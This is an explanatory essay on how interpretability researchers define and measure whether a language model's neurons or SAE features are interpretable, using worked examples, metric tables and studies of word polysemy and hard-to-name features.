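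Researchers can also treat groups of neurons as the units of analysis. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) looked for sets of neurons that tend to fire together and built each feature from one set. These features were about as good as published SAE features at detecting concepts, and better at steering the model's text towards them. Features for different weekdays shared a core set of neurons and differed in a few others, which promoted or suppressed particular days.

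## What "interpretable" is taken to mean

Researchers use at least six criteria for whether a neuron is interpretable, and a single study often relies on just one or two. For example, neuron 5039 in Gemma 3 4B fires on both "red" and "transparent", and also when the model translates the Russian word for "red". A researcher who requires one concept per neuron would call it uninterpretable, but one who requires only a recurring pattern among its strongest activations would not.

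### Six criteria

The most lenient criterion is that some pattern recurs among the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Geva and colleagues required a pattern to appear in at least three of 25 such inputs, so a neuron could pass even if it responded to several unrelated things.

Elhage and colleagues instead required one rule to explain at least 80% of the strongest firings. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) applied a similar test to 430 neurons that respond to images. A language model described what the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron had in common, and two language models judged whether each of those images fitted the description. About 83% did. However, the researchers had selected the neurons in each layer whose top images were most alike, so typical neurons would probably score lower.

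Reliable detection is more demanding, because the neuron must fire when a concept is present and stay inactive when it is absent. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires only on pets. Recall is again the share of the neuron's firings that fit a description, and precision is the share of fitting pictures on which it fires. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that fit the description and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

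| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Looking only at what activates a neuron measures recall, which can't show whether the neuron detects pets or animals in general. To find metrics that avoid such mistakes, the researchers ran two tests on a correct set of labels, deleting half of them in one and adding wrong ones in the other, and checked whether the score fell. Only five of 18 metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve.

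*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) uses a variant of this criterion that scores a neuron by how clearly its activations separate concepts. A neuron that fires strongly on contracts and weakly on recipes could score well even though it responds to both.

A fourth criterion is that a short description predicts the neuron's activations, which OpenAI measured with its explanation score. Researchers have to decide whether the description should predict only when a unit fires or also how strongly. Zhang and Wang require both. In their test, a language model uses a description to rank three texts that activate the unit at low, medium and high levels. They checked the test on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the high and medium levels. The ranking test scored the correct description higher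 for all 80 features, while tests that only check whether a feature fires scored it higher for at most 22.

The requirement that a neuron have a single causal role is about its effect on the model's behaviour. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, for example, a neuron that fired on both Korean text and citations but affected only how the model handles Korean would not be polysemantic.

Finally, some researchers consider a neuron interpretable only if splitting it into smaller parts would not improve the explanation. *DUNE* (2026) splits polysemantic neurons into subunits and describes each one separately. A neuron fails this criterion if the separate descriptions work better than a single description of the whole neuron.

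### One neuron under all six criteria

Suppose a sample of 10,000 tokens includes 500 from legal documents, and a researcher has labelled a neuron "legal text". The table shows how often the neuron fires, with activations simplified to three levels.

| Activation | Legal tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 3 |
| 2 | 183 | 197 |
| 0 | 300 | 9,300 |

Legal text accounts for 85% of the 20 strongest firings but only 50% of all 400. Most of the other firings are on recipes, assembly instructions and the rules of games.

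The neuron easily passes Geva's rule, since at least 17 of its top 25 examples are legal, and it also passes the 80% rule. But it detects legal text poorly. It fires on only 200 of the 500 legal tokens, a recall of 0.40, and half the tokens it fires on are not legal, a precision of 0.50. Its F1 score is therefore 0.44 and its IoU is 0.29. Researchers have no agreed pass mark for these scores, but a detector that makes this many errors is hardly reliable.

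How well the description predicts the neuron's activations depends on the text used to test it. Suppose a simulator predicts 1 on every legal token and 0 elsewhere. Over the whole sample, its predictions have a correlation of 0.40 with the neuron's activations. If the test uses only the 20 strongest activations and 20 random tokens, one of which is legal and none of which activate the neuron, the correlation is 0.80, enough to put the neuron among the best-explained 1% in OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL.

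To test for a single causal role, the researcher switches the neuron off. The probability of words such as "must" and "shall" falls from 12% to 8% in legal text and from 9% to 6% in recipes and rules, and little else changes. The neuron passes this test because it promotes words of obligation in both settings.

The researcher could also split the neuron into a legal unit and an instructions unit. This would make it easier to predict when the neuron fires, so by that standard the neuron fails the last criterion. But both units would promote the same words, so the split would not better explain the neuron's effect on the output.

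| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some recurring pattern | At least 17 of the top 25 examples | Pass |
| One rule for 80% of the strongest firings | 85% | Pass |
| Reliable detection of legal text | F1 of 0.44 | Fail |
| A short description predicts activations | Correlation of 0.80 or 0.40 | Depends on the text |
| A single causal role | Promotes words of obligation | Pass |
| No useful further decomposition | Splitting helps explain the inputs but not the effect | Depends on what is being explained |

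### How often the criteria agree

The example shows that the criteria are logically independent, but they could still usually agree on real neurons. *DUNE* reports four automated tests on layer 13 of a small Gemma 3 model, comparing the model's own units with features from three sizes of SAE. In one, the intruder test, a judge must pick out the text that doesn't belong with the others.

| Units | AutoInterp | Intruder | Embedding | Simulation |
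|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own units | 63.4 | 20.5 | 71.7 | 2.0 |
| Small SAE | 80.2 | 32.1 | 82.4 | 6.8 |
| Medium SAE | 76.3 | 28.7 | 80.0 | 5.7 |
| Large SAE | 73.3 | 26.3 | 74.4 | 5.4 |

All four tests rank the four sets of units in the same order, so any of them would do for comparing how interpretable the sets are. But the scores differ widely from test to test. To judge whether the model's own units are interpretable at all, a researcher would have to decide what a score of 71.7 on one test and 2.0 on another means.

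*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also found that stability, a structural measure, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with monosemanticity across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE.

Tests of interpretability can agree on average but disagree about individual units. Among the GPT-2 XL neurons with the highest explanation scores, those scores had almost no relationship to how reliably the neurons detected what their explanations described. The four tests in *DUNE* also all concern the text that activates a unit, so their agreement is little evidence about the unit's causal role.

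A small experiment in Brian Huang's *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing* connects what a neuron detects with its effect on the model's predictions. Huang selected the ten neurons in GPT-2 small whose activations best matched an ideal preposition detector. At each position in a text, Huang then replaced a neuron's activation with one from another text, matching prepositions with prepositions and other words with other words. If the neuron only distinguishes prepositions from other words, these replacements should leave the predictions unchanged.

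For all ten neurons, matched replacements changed the model's output probabilities less than random ones did. The three best detectors also had the largest relative improvement over random replacement, though ten neurons are too few to establish a trend. The results were inconsistent when Huang instead measured the loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct next token. For two neurons, random replacement improved the model's predictions. Conclusions about a neuron's causal role therefore depend on which effect the researcher measures.

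Even the best candidates that Huang inspected by hand sometimes fired on unrelated tokens. Huang therefore proposed measuring how monosemantic a neuron is instead of classifying it as monosemantic or not. A yes-or-no classification is less of a problem in the toy networks that Jermyn and colleagues studied. They called their cut-off of 0.999 arbitrary, but a large group of neurons scored almost exactly 1, so a somewhat lower cut-off would still have identified that group. If most neurons in language models fall along a continuum, the share that counts as monosemantic will depend much more on the cut-off.

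### An argument for two of the criteria

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers have used these criteria for three different purposes. It counts five criteria, treating the two rules about strongest activations as one because both test whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs. According to the paper, some criteria provide evidence, but not proof, that a unit is monosemantic, while others describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand.

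Only two of the five criteria define monosemanticity itself. The unit must represent exactly one variable that causally affects the model's computation, and splitting the unit must not explain anything more at the researcher's chosen level of detail. Of the other three, coherent inputs and reliable detection seem to be evidence of monosemanticity, while a short description seems to help people understand the unit.

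The distinction matters for neurons that meet some criteria and not others. A neuron might fire on all legal text and nothing else, but have an output that no later part of the model uses. It would fail the paper's definition because it plays no part in the computation. Another neuron might track one variable that takes a page to describe, so it could be monosemantic but hard to understand.

According to the paper, separating the three purposes "dissolves much of the apparent disagreement in the literature". This seems right for the two annotation studies. Geva's 100% and Anthropic's 35% come from different tests of coherent inputs, so a researcher can accept both, and neither is a count of neurons that meet the paper's definition.

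Even with a clearer definition, researchers would still have to measure how many neurons meet it. They would need to take a random sample of neurons, intervene on each across a wide range of text, and check whether one variable accounts for its effects. The annotation studies didn't intervene on neurons. Arora and colleagues did, but only on neurons they had selected for particular tasks. Researchers could therefore agree on the definition and still disagree about whether most neurons are monosemantic or almost none are.

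Different definitions cannot explain results that differ under the same rule, such as the higher pass rate of SoLU models under the 80% rule.

Researchers can also disagree about the level of detail at which to describe a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) argues that the causally relevant variables in a network depend on which abstract description of its computation one uses. If the rules for matching a description to a network are too loose, they may allow too many claims about what the network represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats how to decompose a network as an open problem with underlying philosophical questions, including what makes a good mechanistic explanation.

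Zhang and Wang describe two features in an SAE trained on Pythia-160M that are clearly different, judged by the text that activates them. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, at least one of the two fired at 366 positions, but both fired at only seven.

The researchers then added each feature's direction to the model's activations at positions where neither feature had fired. The two directions raised the score of the token "aim" by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 logits), and their effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Explaining when these features fire requires two variables, though one might be enough to explain their effect in this experiment. Under the definition, there is no reason to prefer either explanation until the researcher has chosen what to explain.

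### Is "bank" one concept or two?

Even when researchers agree on the level of detail, they can disagree about what counts as one concept. If a neuron fires on "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers, it could be responding to two unrelated meanings or to a single word. Standard measures of polysemanticity don't distinguish between these cases.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the effects of word and meaning with a 2×2 design. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings from sentences in which people had marked each word's sense, and compared MLP neuron activations on pairs of words in context.

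| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, for example, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. The researchers divide this difference by the full range of similarity, from unrelated words to the same word with the same meaning, which gives 0.45 for this model. If the effects of word and meaning add together, as the researchers' checks suggest, the shared word accounts for about 73% of the range and the shared meaning for 27%.

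The effect of the word form weakens in deeper layers. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Much of the overlap may come from the token embedding, the vector with which a model starts processing a token, because it is the same for both senses of "bank". GPT-2's embeddings alone give a ratio of 0.71. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the overlap does not come only from the embeddings, because the first layer's ratio is higher. But in GPT-2 it is only slightly higher, and the ratio in every later layer is below that of the embeddings. This pattern fits a model whose early layers mainly represent the word form and whose later layers increasingly represent its meaning in context.

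The researchers then looked at neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic. About 57% of the input pairs that activated the same flagged neuron shared a word form. This figure covers only words with several meanings, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary text. Correcting the scores for word form in GPT-2 reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers.

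The two results differ partly because one counts pairs of inputs and the other counts neurons. Suppose a neuron fires on both senses of "bank" and also on "violin". Most of its activating pairs may share the word "bank", but it still responds to two unrelated words after a correction for word form. The correction also covered only the 50 neurons that best detected each word, about 1.6% of a layer, and the researchers consider the result a lower bound. Shared words may therefore explain much of the measured overlap, but correcting for them has so far changed the classification of only about one flagged neuron in ten.

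The study's category of "sense-blind" units includes both units that detect a particular word and units that fire on almost everything. A unit is sense-blind for a word if its activations differ little between the word's two meanings. The researchers' main SAE example, feature 5132 in GPT-2, is sense-blind for 232 different words and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They say it encodes lexical form, but a feature that responds to "foot", "church", "dance" and hundreds of other words doesn't identify any of them. Some of the active SAE features they found to blend word senses (18% to 36%) could be similarly unselective.

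Switching neurons off gives a clearer contrast. In GPT-2, removing neurons selective for one sense of a word raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing the same number of neurons that did not distinguish the senses had little effect on either set of sentences (−0.07 and +0.17, respectively). The selective neurons therefore matter more for meaning, although all these effects are small.

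Ait Hou and Hwa conclude only that a neuron's response to both senses of a word shouldn't count as evidence of superposition. Whether such a neuron is monosemantic is a separate question, which depends partly on the definition. Elhage's instructions gave the word "apple" as an acceptable rule, so a neuron that fired only on "bank" would have passed. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) defines a concept as an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. Both a particular word and each of its meanings seem to qualify, and the definition doesn't determine which to count.

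### Features that people find hard to name

A definition of "interpretable" that relies on what most people recognise excludes any property that the model uses but people have no concept for. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues raised the possibility that some neurons that look meaningless represent "alien features", which are real features that people find difficult to understand. They noted that features can seem incomprehensible at first and become obvious once someone proposes the right hypothesis.

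One of their neurons appears to fire on numbers only when they count people. The label "numbers" would cover every firing, but the neuron doesn't fire on most numbers. An annotator who saw only the strongest activations could easily choose that label and judge the neuron interpretable without understanding it.

The invented "legal text" neuron shows the opposite error. Suppose a second researcher notices that contracts, recipes and game rules all tell people what to do, and relabels the neuron "instructions and obligations". Precision rises from 0.40 to 0.80, recall from 0.50 to 0.90, and the F1 score from 0.44 to 0.85. The new label turns a poor detector into a good one, although the neuron's activations are the same.

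If a description predicts a neuron's activations well on a fair sample of text, then a good description of that neuron exists. The failure of every description tried is weaker evidence, because the neuron may have no simple meaning or nobody may have thought of the right description. The 65% of neurons that Anthropic's annotators rejected in ordinary models could include both kinds. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguish neurons that are "easily interpretable" from those that would make sense after a longer investigation.

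Defining a feature raises the same problem. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but this would exclude anything unfamiliar that a model discovers. They mainly had in mind a different definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large model would devote a neuron to. This definition does not depend on human judgement, but it is difficult to apply because nobody can inspect the hypothetical larger model. They also warned against settling on a definition too early.

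Researchers can measure a unit's coherence without naming what it represents. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor a separate model to judge which inputs are similar. An earlier score for images did use a separate model, and counted a unit as monosemantic if that model represented the activating images as similar. The newer score could in principle identify a coherent unit that no person can describe. A high score would not show what the unit represents or whether the model uses it.

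Some units may have no meaning on their own. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions a common assumption in work on SAEs, that each unit represents something people can interpret in isolation. The three Gemma neurons that respond to the Russian word for "red" may have no individual meaning, if they identify the colour only in combination.

By some criteria, interpretability is a property of the neuron alone, while by others it also depends on the observer. The text that activates a neuron and the effects of switching it off are the same whoever studies the model, but whether a short description fits those facts also depends on the concepts available to the person or program writing it. OpenAI's explanation scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, even though the neurons stayed the same. Zhang and Wang likewise note that evidence from automated descriptions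 depends on the explainer, the evaluator, the text and the level of detail.

A percentage of interpretable neurons is incomplete without a statement of who had to understand them and with how much effort. A causal definition does not depend on a reader, but it leaves out part of what people usually mean by "interpretable". A neuron with a single role that nobody can describe may be no more useful than a polysemantic one to someone trying to check what a model is doing.
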